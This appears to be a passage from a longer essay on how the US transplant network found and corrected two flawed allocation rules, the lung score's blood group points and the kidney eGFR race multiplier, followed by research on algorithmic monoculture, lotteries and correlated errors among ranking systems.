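The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), overseen by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), makes the rules for every transplant waiting list in the United States. In recent years it has corrected two rules that held back large groups of patients. On the lung list, a new score gave too little credit to people with blood group O, and the OPTN changed it after six and a half months. On the kidney list, a race multiplier in a laboratory equation from 2009 delayed the start of Black patients' waiting time, and the OPTN banned the multiplier in 2022. The lung score is a sum of points, some of them from survival models like the liver scheme's, and the kidney equation is a regression formula that laboratories apply to a blood test, so neither is AI.

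### Blood group points in the lung score

Until 9 March 2023, the computer sorted lung candidates into classes, such as "same blood group as the donor, within 250 nautical miles", and ranked the people in each class by urgency and expected survival. The OPTN then replaced the classes with a composite allocation score. Each candidate gets a score out of 100 for each donor, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer.

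*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the weights used in lung allocation. Expected survival for a year without a transplant and expected survival for five years after one are each worth up to 25 points. Being under 18 is worth up to 20 points, having once donated an organ 5, and being close to the donor hospital 10. The remaining 15 points are for traits that make a suitable donor hard to find: 5 for blood group, 5 for height and 5 for antibodies that would attack many donors' tissue.

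Blood group matters because compatibility runs one way. People in group O can generally take lungs only from group O donors, but people in every group can take lungs from group O donors. The designers used donors from 2019 to work out what share of lungs each group would have to refuse, and turned the shares into points along a steep curve. If x is the share of donors a candidate can't use, the published points fit the formula

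points = 5 × (100^x − 1)/99.

The same curve applied to antibodies, where it makes sense because some patients react to 99% of donors and should get nearly all 5 points. But no blood group rules out more than half of the donors, and at the halfway point the curve reaches only 9% of its maximum. A candidate in group O therefore got 0.455 points out of a nominal 5.

| Blood group | Donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
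|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a group O donor's lungs become available, and the two leading candidates are a group O patient with 30 points before blood group is counted and a group A patient with 31. Thirty points is typical of people who get a transplant. Under the March version, their totals are 30.5 and 31.0, so the group A patient gets the lungs. The old classes would have put the group O patient first if both were in the same zone. The group A patient could also have used lungs from a group A donor, but the group O patient has to wait for another group O donor.

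### A simulation that ignored blood groups

The OPTN had tested the score before launch. In 2021 the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data under a federal contract, simulated several versions. In all of them, group O candidates got transplants faster than under the old system. The lung committee had considered giving blood group more weight, but on these figures extra points would have been unfair to other candidates. An analysis by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported the same conclusion, so the committee left the points low.

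The simulator mistakenly let recipients take lungs from donors of any blood group, so many of the extra transplants for group O patients were ones that no surgeon would perform. A simple table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood group would have exposed the mistake, because no group A lungs should have gone to group O patients.

The committee did, however, include transplants by blood group in its monitoring plan, and the first report came out on 13 July 2023. Transplants for group O fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other group rose. Group O's share of all transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although about half of the people on the list were in group O.

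The fall from 308 to 276 could have been chance, since the difference between two counts of that size typically varies by about 24. The fall in the share is about four times what chance would typically produce. Staff at SRTR then looked into why the real figures contradicted their simulation, and found the mistake.

The repair was quick by the standards of organ allocation. The OPTN cut the public comment period to two weeks, and its board approved new points on 22 September. The points took effect on 27 September, eleven weeks after the monitoring report. The United Kingdom's liver scheme took almost three years to get from the same stage to new baselines for cancer patients.

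The new scale gives group O the full 5 points and follows a gentler curve. In the example above, the group O patient now ranks first, with 35.0 points to 31.3. A group A patient with 35 points from everything else would still come first, because the committee wanted very ill patients to keep their priority whatever their blood group. The committee considered eleven scales. It rejected those that tied group O's points to how ill group O patients currently were, because someone would have had to keep updating them. In its response to the proposal, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, warned that a full 5 points might overcorrect in favor of group O.

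### Transplant rates before and after

The correction didn't go too far. In *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, Weiss and Hawkins (2024) compared transplant rates over three 163-day periods, one each under the old system, the first version of the score and the corrected version. They measured transplants per 100 years of total patient waiting time. The rates exceed 100 because most lung patients wait for weeks or months.

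| Blood group | Old system | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| A | 324 | 470 | 437 |
| B | 353 | 518 | 479 |
| AB | 440 | 897 | 989 |

The correction returned group O's transplant rate to its level under the old system, while groups A and B kept most of their gains. A group O patient's transplant rate was 79% of a group A patient's under the old system, 46% under the first version and 60% after the correction. The AB figures rest on fewer than 80 patients in each period and could easily be off by a third, but the figures for the other groups are fairly reliable.

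Who received the lungs explains most of this. Transplants from group O donors rose from 665 under the old system to 766 under the first version, but the number that went to group O patients hardly changed, from 570 to 568, so the whole increase went to patients in other groups. After the correction, group O patients received 674 of the 758 transplants from group O donors.

Results across all groups showed no sign of a problem. Weiss and Hawkins found that the transplant rate rose by 16% in the score's first year, and that deaths and removals from the list for being too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years.

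Hospitals could partly compensate by asking a national review board to raise a patient's score. The number of registrations with at least one such request rose from 169 in the year before the score took effect to 307 in the year after. Part of the rise may have occurred because the new system allowed more kinds of request, but the monthly number fell after the OPTN corrected the points. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, note that these exceptions went disproportionately to group O candidates, so the score by itself may have been worse for them than the transplant rates suggest.

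Estimates of the damage vary widely. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the OPTN estimated a loss of roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, and a University of Colorado team later estimated 138. Lyden and colleagues estimate that group O would have had 58 more transplants (95% confidence interval 35 to 81) in the first 201 days if the corrected points had been in force from the start. This estimate compares the first version with its replacement, so it does not show how group O would have done under the old system. It also comes from SRTR, which had run the faulty simulation, and Valapour had co-written the report on that simulation.

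They estimate that the corrected points would have prevented about 4.6 deaths in group O and caused about 4.8 in groups A and B, leaving the total at about 105. These numbers are small and exploratory, but the steady total matches the liver simulations.

The correction also had a side effect. Tall candidates get lungs faster than short ones, and this gap narrowed after September 2023, although the points for height had not changed. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one item in a composite score alters the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected ways.

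Group O candidates have continued to receive transplants at a lower rate than others. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report 271 transplants per 100 patient-years for group O in 2024, compared with 908 for AB. They caution that such differences are unfair only if equally sick patients have unequal chances, and death rates on the list were similar for most blood groups that year. But group O still had the lowest transplant rate after Lyden and colleagues adjusted for how ill candidates were.

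In October 2025 the lung committee reviewed the two full years since the correction. The minutes record that every blood group was getting transplants faster than before the score existed, but group O had gained least (OPTN, 2025). Some group O lungs had gone to patients in other blood groups whose need wasn't especially urgent. New simulations indicated that giving blood group more weight would narrow the gap without raising total deaths. Changing how points were assigned within the existing maximum of 5 would achieve little, because group O already received all 5.

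Part of the remaining gap comes from departures from the official order, not from the score. Organ procurement organisations, which arrange donations locally, sometimes skip that order, often because time is running out. When they follow the order, 87% of group O donors' lungs go to group O patients, compared with 78% when they don't.

### The race multiplier

The kidney error arose before any patients were ranked. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring this rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A lower estimated rate, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the eGFR by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the developers' data had, on average, a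 higher measured rate than other people with the same creatinine level. A doctor who applied this average to a patient based on recorded race could easily misjudge that patient's kidney function.

For an adult who isn't on dialysis, waiting time for a kidney starts to count only when the eGFR is 20 or lower. The kidney list weights waiting time heavily, so a patient whose time starts late stays behind people who fell ill at the same time for as long as they are all waiting.

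The arithmetic is short. The reported value is the unadjusted value times 1.159. A Black patient with an unadjusted value of 20 therefore had a reported value of 23.2, and collected no waiting time. The reported value reached 20 only when the unadjusted value had fallen to

20 / 1.159 = 17.3.

The patient had to lose another 2.7 units of kidney function first. Someone losing 3 units a year would start eleven months late, and someone losing 1.5 units a year would start 22 months late, so the delay was longest for people whose disease progressed slowly. Starting dialysis also starts the clock, so some patients reached it that way, having lost time in which they might have had a transplant and avoided dialysis altogether. (The equations that have since replaced this one were fitted afresh without race, so the exact difference varies from patient to patient.)

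Hundreds of hospitals resembled parallel rankers in that they ran their own clinics, employed their own kidney specialists and decided for themselves whom to put on the list. But their decisions weren't independent, because they started from the same kind of laboratory value. A Black patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital would probably have been given the same value, 23.2. The equation was a common cause of the hospitals' decisions, as a shared training target can be for the outputs of machine-learning models.

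A hospital could not be sure of avoiding the error by dropping the multiplier on its own. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) reminded transplant centres that had never used a race-adjusted equation that their patients' files might still contain race-adjusted results from before referral.

### Giving back the waiting time

The OPTN's board voted to ban race-adjusted values in June 2022, and the ban applied from July. It protected people whose kidneys were still failing but didn't help those already on the list whose start dates were too late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a second rule to make those dates earlier. The board unanimously approved it on 5 December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023.

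Every kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to find the Black candidates on its list whose reported value had been above 20 when a race-neutral calculation would have given 20 or less. By the same date, it had to send the OPTN the evidence and apply for an earlier start date for them. The OPTN gave each programme a file of its current Black candidates to check. According to the *Implementation notice* from UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network for the government, programmes also had to write to all their listed candidates before and after the review. Programmes must still review people who have joined the list since and apply for earlier start dates for those who qualify.

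The best evidence on the results is a study that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received corrected waiting times. The median gain was 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per candidate, so some must have gained far more than the median.

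Khazanchi and colleagues also examined transplant rates among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. When the corrections began, the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate for other candidates fell equally fast, which suggests that the decline had a general cause and that the benefit wasn't fading. Comparing trends before and after a date can't rule out that something else helped Black candidates at the same time, but the lack of a similar jump among other candidates makes that less likely.

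The study found no significant change for candidates who were not Black (the estimate was a rise of 0.6 per 1,000). With a fixed number of kidneys, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, who are more than twice as numerous.

### Watching and repairing one system

The lung case is good evidence that a single system is easier to monitor. The United States has about 70 lung transplant programmes, so the fall from 308 to 276 transplants is roughly half a transplant per hospital over three months. No hospital could have seen that in its own figures, though some did notice that their group O patients were accumulating. The fall became convincing only when somebody added up the figures for the whole country. If each region had used its own formula, each comparison would have included fewer patients, and there would have been more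 formulas to check.

But the OPTN also needed a date on which the rule had changed and a decision to count by blood group. It had neither for the kidney multiplier. Almost every hospital had used the multiplier for years, so there was no recent "before" to compare with and no large group of unaffected hospitals whose Black patients joined the list earlier. Regional variety would have helped by providing such a group. Central monitoring is good at catching a new fault but may miss an old one because it looks normal.

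Monitoring also depends on the data. The lung score awards up to 5 points for antibodies, using the same curve that disadvantaged group O patients, but monitoring can't show whether those points are fair. Hospitals reported antibodies inconsistently before the score was introduced, and they still enter them mainly to screen out unsuitable donors. Valapour and colleagues consider the data too unreliable for comparing patients, so an error as large as the one for blood group could remain undetected.

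The advantage of central control is clearer when a fault has to be fixed. The OPTN changed three numbers in a table, and every lung candidate in the country had a new score on the same day. Hospitals didn't have to do anything for their patients to get the new points, according to the OPTN's notice of the change, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). If 70 programmes had each used their own formula with the same fault, each would have had to find the fault and agree to fix it.

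A single rule also applied to every kidney list, but correcting the error took longer because it was in old laboratory results held by many hospitals and clinics. Someone had to find and recalculate a result for each patient. Patients who had seldom had blood tests presumably found it hardest to prove they were entitled to a correction, and they may well be the ones who had received the least care.

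The corrections help only people on the list. They came too late for anyone who had died waiting. They also can't help a patient whose doctor saw a reported value of 23 and didn't make a referral, unless that patient is referred later, and nobody has a record of who those patients are. Likewise, the new points for lungs applied only to future offers and came too late for group O patients who had died between March and September 2023.

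The power to change every list at once also makes it easy to introduce a new fault. In autumn 2025, HRSA was concerned that procurement organisations were bypassing the official order more often since the lung score was introduced, and the board asked the lung committee for changes within weeks. On 20 November, according to OPTN (2025), the committee said that the short deadline had limited its modelling and that the bypassing was already declining. Its members were unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score. If the board insisted, the committee advised raising the weight on distance from 10 to 15 points and no further, because its simulations showed more deaths on the list at higher weights. The board adopted the increase that day as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, without the usual public comment beforehand.

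Every other weight shrinks in proportion to make room. The maximum for blood group falls from 5 points to 4.72, and group O's lead over group A falls from 4.70 to 4.44. The reduction is small, and the committee's modelling suggested that a new scale for distance would offset most of the harm to group O. But it goes against the committee's finding, five weeks earlier, that group O needed more weight.

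The new weights took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure, which expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, and ISHLT campaigned against the weights. ISHLT fears they will restrict access, especially for group O candidates. Public comment closed on 3 July.

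## A model of two employers: when separate, less accurate rankings do better

The liver and lung scores did harm because part of each formula was wrong. A shared ranking can also lower the quality of decisions without such a flaw, even if it is more accurate than the rankings it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in 2021 with a model of two employers whose rankings contain only random error.

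Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The errors in the two private rankings and the vendor's ranking are independent of one another. The firms hire in random order. The first firm takes the top candidate in its chosen ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available in its chosen ranking. Candidates accept any offer.

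### One good candidate and two jobs

Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two equally weak. A private ranking puts the good candidate first, second or third with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. For the shared ranking, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

The firm that hires first gets the good candidate if that candidate ranks first in the ranking it uses, so its chance is 0.55 with the shared ranking and 0.50 with its own separate ranking.

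If both firms share, the second firm takes the runner-up on the same list, who is the good candidate with probability 0.27.

If the first firm used the shared ranking and the second uses its own, the good candidate is still available with probability 0.45. The second firm then hires the good candidate if its own ranking puts them first (probability 0.50), or second behind the person the first firm hired. Its ranking puts the good candidate second with probability 0.30, and half the time the weak candidate ranked first is the one already hired, which adds 0.15. The second firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is therefore 0.45 × (0.50 + 0.15) = 0.2925. The same reasoning gives the other two rows of the table.

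| First firm's ranking | Second firm's ranking | First firm succeeds | Second firm succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.820 |
| Shared | Its own | 0.55 | 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925 | 0.8425 |
| Its own | Shared | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.685 = 0.3425 | 0.8425 |
| Its own | Its own | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325 | 0.825 |

A firm doesn't know whether it will hire first, so its overall chance is the average of its chances in the two positions.

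| | Rival shares | Rival uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | (0.55 + 0.27)/2 = 0.410 | (0.55 + 0.3425)/2 = 0.446 |
| This firm uses its own | (0.50 + 0.2925)/2 = 0.396 | (0.50 + 0.325)/2 = 0.413 |

The vendor's ranking gives the firm a better chance in both columns, so each firm should choose it whatever its rival does. But when both do, the pair hires the good candidate with probability 0.820, compared with 0.825 when neither does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

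The gap is only one good hire in 200 rounds, and it appears only within a narrow range of accuracy. Suppose the vendor steadily improves its ranking, so that for every five percentage points added to the chance that the good candidate is ranked first, the chance of being ranked second falls by three points and third by two. Firms then choose to share the ranking, and do worse as a result, only while it puts the good candidate first between 52.4% and 56.25% of the time. Below that range, a firm does better with its own ranking when its rival uses the vendor's. Above it, two firms that share the ranking do better than two that use separate ones.

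The two firms are most likely to hire the good candidate, with a combined chance of 0.8425, when one uses the vendor's shared ranking and the other uses its own. If the shared ranking has put a weak candidate first, it has the good candidate last 40% of the time (0.18/0.45), whereas a fresh private ranking would miss that candidate only 35% of the time. The private ranking is less accurate overall, but it is the better guide in this case because its errors are independent of the shared ranking's. However, the firm with its own ranking can raise its chance of hiring the good candidate from 0.396 to 0.410 by switching to the vendor's, which lowers its rival's chance by 0.036.

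### Why the theorem holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result for rankings whose quality varies smoothly with an accuracy setting. More accuracy must give a better first choice, and very high accuracy must give the true order. They add two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. This means that the firm hiring second prefers a fresh list to the one its rival has used. In the example, if the shared ranking were only as accurate as the private ones, a fresh list would give the second firm a chance of 0.325 and the used list 0.30.
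- A firm hiring second with its own ranking must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. In the example its chance is 0.325 after a rival with a private ranking and 0.2925 after a rival with the shared one.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose, even though both would do better if neither used it.

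The proof starts with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the private ones. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own, because whoever hires second does better with a separate ranking. The other firm would prefer the shared ranking if it were perfect, so as the shared ranking improves, there must be a level of accuracy at which that firm is indifferent (52.4% in the example). At that level, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does equally well with either one. But a firm using its own ranking would do better still if its rival also used a private one, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. At this level of accuracy, two firms with separate rankings therefore do better than two that share. A very slight further increase in accuracy makes each firm strictly prefer to share, but most of that gap remains.

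The conditions hold for any number of candidates in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. When scores have normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the conditions only for three candidates. The conditions can also fail. With 15 candidates and Laplace-distributed errors, where large mistakes are more common, the second firm can do better with the list its rival has already used. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on the list by drawing again from the remaining candidates, a used list is as good as a fresh one, so sharing makes no difference.

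The losses are small in the paper's own examples too. In a case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing a ranker lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a loss this small could persist without anybody noticing. A service choosing between one ranker and several has stronger reasons than this loss for either choice, but the theorem shows that testing rankers one at a time can't determine which choice is better.

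### Many employers and many applicants

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends the analysis to many firms, and to applicants who prefer some firms to others. Each firm offers a job to everyone whose score reaches its cut-off, and each applicant takes their favourite offer. The cut-offs settle at the level that exactly fills the jobs. A score is the applicant's true value plus a random error, which is the same at every firm if the firms share a ranking and different at each firm if they don't.

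Cut-offs are higher with separate rankings, because each applicant has many chances of a lucky score. Suppose that 25 firms between them have jobs for half of the applicants, who are all equally good. With a shared ranking, half of the applicants must clear the cut-off to fill the jobs. With separate rankings, only about 2.7% can clear each firm's cut-off, because an applicant's chance of clearing at least one is then 1 − 0.973²⁵, or roughly one half.

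Firms gain from separate rankings. An applicant gets a job if their highest score from any firm clears the cut-off, and with enough firms, everyone's largest error in their favor is about the same size. Only true value then separates the applicants, so the firms together hire almost exactly the best people, even though no single firm knows who they are. Extra firms add no information if they all use the same ranking.

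This result depends on very large errors being rare. In a follow-up, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg show that it reverses when such errors are common enough. An applicant's highest score then mostly reflects one very large error, and employers in a large market with separate rankings hire at random.

Applicants who get jobs are better off with the shared ranking, because anyone who clears the cut-off clears it everywhere and can pick their favourite firm. But a single bad score excludes some strong applicants from every firm. Separate rankings also favour people who can send many applications, whereas extra applications don't improve anyone's chance of a job under a shared ranking.

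Peng and Garg tested the theory on income records for 13,593 people in Texas. They trained simple logistic regression models to predict who had a high income, then compared five firms using five different models with five firms all using one of them. In 47 of 50 sets of models, the different models picked more high earners than any single shared model. In California, this happened in only 19 of 50 sets, although the different models beat the average shared model in 44. The models' errors came from real data, so they are better evidence than simulated noise. But each model used only two of the ten available facts about a person, so the errors probably overlapped less than those of rival suppliers working from the same complete records.

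Correlation can also differ between groups. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, by Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, shows that people whose scores agree more closely from one college to the next are more likely to end up with no place. Suppose that two colleges each accept the top 30% of both groups. If one group's two scores are independent, both colleges reject 0.7², or 49%, of its members. If the other group's two scores are identical, both reject 70%. An auditor who checked each college separately would find no inequality. The paper's examples include Chile's school system, which gives children priority at a school that a sibling attends. That priority usually applies at only one school, so it lowers the correlation for whichever group has it more often.

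Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, ask how bad the two-firm result can get. (Robert Kleinberg is not the Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) They allow any number of firms, each choosing among private advisers and public ones, which give the same ranking to every firm that consults them. If no firm wants to change its adviser, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best choice of advisers could achieve.

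The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. Some of the people firms would hire in the best arrangement have actually been hired already by firms that went earlier. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the actual total is at least half as large, because it includes them. If they account for less than half, more than half of the best total was still available, and each firm could have had its part by switching to the adviser it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

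Half of the best total is a worst case that requires a contrived set of advisers. In the three-candidate example, sharing achieves 97%. The guarantee assumes that every adviser is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order is (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the best total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the actual total, which is 5 times when δ is one half. If a flaw always puts patient C below patient D, the right order never occurs and the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee therefore covers random error and mild bias, but not the kind of fault found in the transplant scores.

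### Hedden and Raghavan's defence, applied to a waiting list

The moral case against a single ranking is mostly about the people it excludes. Hedden and Raghavan recall Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly turned down for jobs and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. According to Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, over 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same supplier of hiring tools, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that shared suppliers link an applicant's results across employers.

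The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues, in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, that people in Behm's position could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She has in mind software that decides which applications a human will read. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

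Their point about the fixed number of jobs fits a transplant list even better than a labour market, because no ranking can increase the number of livers. But they defend single rankings against the charge of repeated exclusion partly by arguing that any decent algorithm responds to changes in people, such as new qualifications or better performance at work. Patients on a transplant list, however, usually get worse. A patient whom the score underrates eventually climbs the list, but only by becoming more ill than other patients had to be. Creel's argument is therefore stronger for patients than for job applicants, provided that the alternative really has few drawbacks.

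Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a single ranking gives people too little control over their results, or too much. A rejected applicant can learn from one firm's process and do better at the next, which is impossible if all firms reuse one score. But a single known target might encourage people to work on their score instead of their ability. They find that both effects can also be reversed. If half of all colleges accept one entrance test and half accept another, a student with the means to prepare for both gets access to two pools of places. If every college accepts either test, that advantage disappears. This matters less for a waiting list, since patients can do little to change their blood tests. Hospitals have more influence. For example, they asked the American review board to raise the scores of patients in blood group O.

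The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a single ranking may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rank that person low and stop showing the profile, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough series of choices, separate groups identify the better of two options more often than one group with a common record. In their simulations of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate rankings also did better than an ordinary single one. But a single ranking that started with everyone's information pooled made much better hires than either, and learned about as much as the separate ones.

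Transplant medicine has the same problem, because developers can only learn how long people live with a new liver from people who received one. If a score never selects a certain kind of patient, the registry can't show that the score was wrong about them. In the United Kingdom, centres allocate some livers themselves, and the results supply some of the missing evidence. But these livers are riskier, so the results aren't directly comparable.

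Hedden and Raghavan propose pooling information to solve both problems of information. A single ranker that has everything the separate ones have can copy whatever they would have done, so it never needs to do worse. In the three-candidate example, a central body that saw the shared ranking and both private ones, and rejected the candidate least likely to be the good one, would hire the good candidate with probability 0.867, compared with 0.8425 for the best arrangement of two separate firms. Merging only the two private rankings would give 0.825, the same as the firms achieve when they use those rankings separately, because their two choices already make the best possible use of them.

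In one way, such an ensemble is easier to build for a national waiting list, because NHS Blood and Transplant already holds the same kinds of facts about everyone on its list. But rankings based on the same facts can make the same errors, and the figure of 0.867 assumes that the three rankings err independently.

The comparison with hiring fails because a national transplant list has no competitors. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to limit the damage from a poor shared ranking, since a firm that looks for new information can hire good people whom its rivals have missed. The guarantee of half the best total also relies on each firm being free to choose another adviser. A hospital that thinks the transplant score is wrong can't normally use its own ranking for the same organs, and it gains no market share by being right. The public body would have to commission a second ranking itself, and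 it has little incentive to do so while it believes that the first one works. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work and don't claim that their argument applies to it.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no second ranker. The service would allocate some places by lottery, with better odds for people with stronger claims. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires giving some chance to a person whose claim to a scarce good is slightly weaker. In their basic version, each person's chance in a draw is their claim divided by the total claims of everyone still in the draw. The service removes the winner and draws again until the places run out.

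If a waiting list applied this in full, the lottery could come close to ignoring need. In the earlier example of six patients with needs from 90 down to 65, patient A would have a 19% chance of winning the first draw and patient F a 14% chance, although the odds depend on the scale, and a service could choose a steeper one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when claims are unequal. They add that even if Broome is right, the fairest practical system need not be random. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the place to the one with the stronger claim is closer to that than tossing a coin.

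Jain and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on Broome. Scores are uncertain, and a fixed rule repeats the same mistake about the same person every time. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that appear among both high and low earners, so no model using those features could reliably separate them. This supports a narrower lottery, only among people whose scores don't distinguish them. MIT News reports that the proposal doesn't call for randomising every decision equally.

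Suppose the service gives places to the two highest-scoring of the six patients and holds a narrow lottery for the third place among the next three, with equal odds. If the model is sound, those three are C, D and E, in that order. If it has the flaw that subtracts 12 points from A and C, they are the same three people in the order D, E, C. The expected combined need of the patients who get places is therefore 250 either way. Without the lottery, it would be 255 with a sound model and 250 with a flawed one, so the lottery lowers expected combined need by about 2% when the model is sound and doesn't change it when the model is flawed.

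Patient C loses more from a lottery. If the chance of the flaw is 10%, C gets the place 90% of the time without a lottery and only a third of the time with one. In return, the lottery protects C against permanent exclusion. Without it, C has a 10% chance of never getting a place, however often the same contest is repeated. With it, C's chance of still waiting falls to 9% after six rounds and 2% after ten. That trade might suit someone applying for jobs every month, but it is a poor one for a patient who may not survive six rounds, unless the service has strong reasons to suspect the score.

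The lottery also has to be wide enough to include the people the model has misjudged. If the flaw subtracted 30 points instead of 12, C would drop to last place and miss the draw. The usual estimates of uncertainty may not reveal this, because a biased model can give very consistent answers.

The liver scheme already uses chance to protect patients with variant syndromes from flaws in the benefit score. It chooses at random between two lists, which gives these patients a share of the livers that does not depend on the score. But the designers could protect them this way only because they knew in advance that the score would not suit them.

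## Whether separately built models make separate mistakes

In the two-employer model, separate rankings helped because their errors affected different people. Independently developed rankers can still make the same errors if their developers choose the same wrong quantity to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example of a wrong target in 2019. A model that helped select American patients for extra care predicted what each patient would cost instead of how ill they were, and so ranked Black patients too low.

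Cost is a convenient target variable because whoever pays the bills already records it. But a patient's cost depends on how much treatment they get as well as how ill they are. A group that gets less treatment for the same illness will look healthier than it is, however well the model predicts cost.

### A second vendor with the same target

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Groups X and Y each contain 100 people with three chronic conditions, 100 with four, 100 with five and 100 with six. Annual spending per condition is $2,000 in group X but only $1,500 in group Y, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. A care programme has 400 places.

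| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost in group X | Yearly cost in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Six | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Five | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Four | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Three | $6,000 | $4,500 |

A model that perfectly predicts cost gives the places to everyone in group X with four or more conditions and to the people in group Y with six, so group Y gets 100 of the 400 places. If the developer instead trains the model to predict the number of conditions, the places go to everyone with five or six, and group Y gets 200. The patients, input records and statistical method can all stay the same.

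A second vendor that used other records and another method would still rank a group X patient with four conditions ($8,000) above a group Y patient with five ($7,500), because that order is correct for cost. Averaging several vendors' predictions can even make the sicker patient less likely to rank first. If each vendor's predictions contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, a single vendor puts the sicker patient first 36% of the time, by chance. The average of five vendors does so only 21% of the time, because averaging brings the score closer to the true cost. An auditor could trace the kidney equation to the laboratory because it was a shared input, but vendors that share a target may have no data, code or staff in common.

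### Programs written apart

Engineers who build safety systems sometimes commission several versions of one program from different programmers and combine the programs' outputs by vote. This helps if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do by having programmers independently write versions of the same program and running them all on the same inputs. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

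Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers don't copy one another. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version independently fails on a fifth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.2% of all inputs, and two versions fail together on 1% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04%. That is a hundred times the 0.0004% (0.2% of 0.2%) expected if failures were independent across all inputs. Medical records contain difficult inputs too, such as a rare disease or a half-empty file, and any ranker that uses the file is more likely to rank that patient wrongly.

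### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization as the ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected if errors were independent. Those two programs would score 100. If two banks each wrongly reject 20 of the same 100 creditworthy applicants, independent errors would lead both banks to reject about 4 of the same people (20% of 20%). If both reject 12 of the same people, the ratio is 3.

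The ratio has a ceiling that depends on the error rate, so comparing ratios between models with different error rates can be misleading. The two banks can't both reject more than 20 people, so their ratio can't exceed 5. The ceiling is 2 for two models that are each wrong half the time, and 100 for two that are each wrong 1% of the time. A ratio of 2 therefore means that the two less accurate models make all the same mistakes, but that the two more accurate ones share only 2% of theirs.

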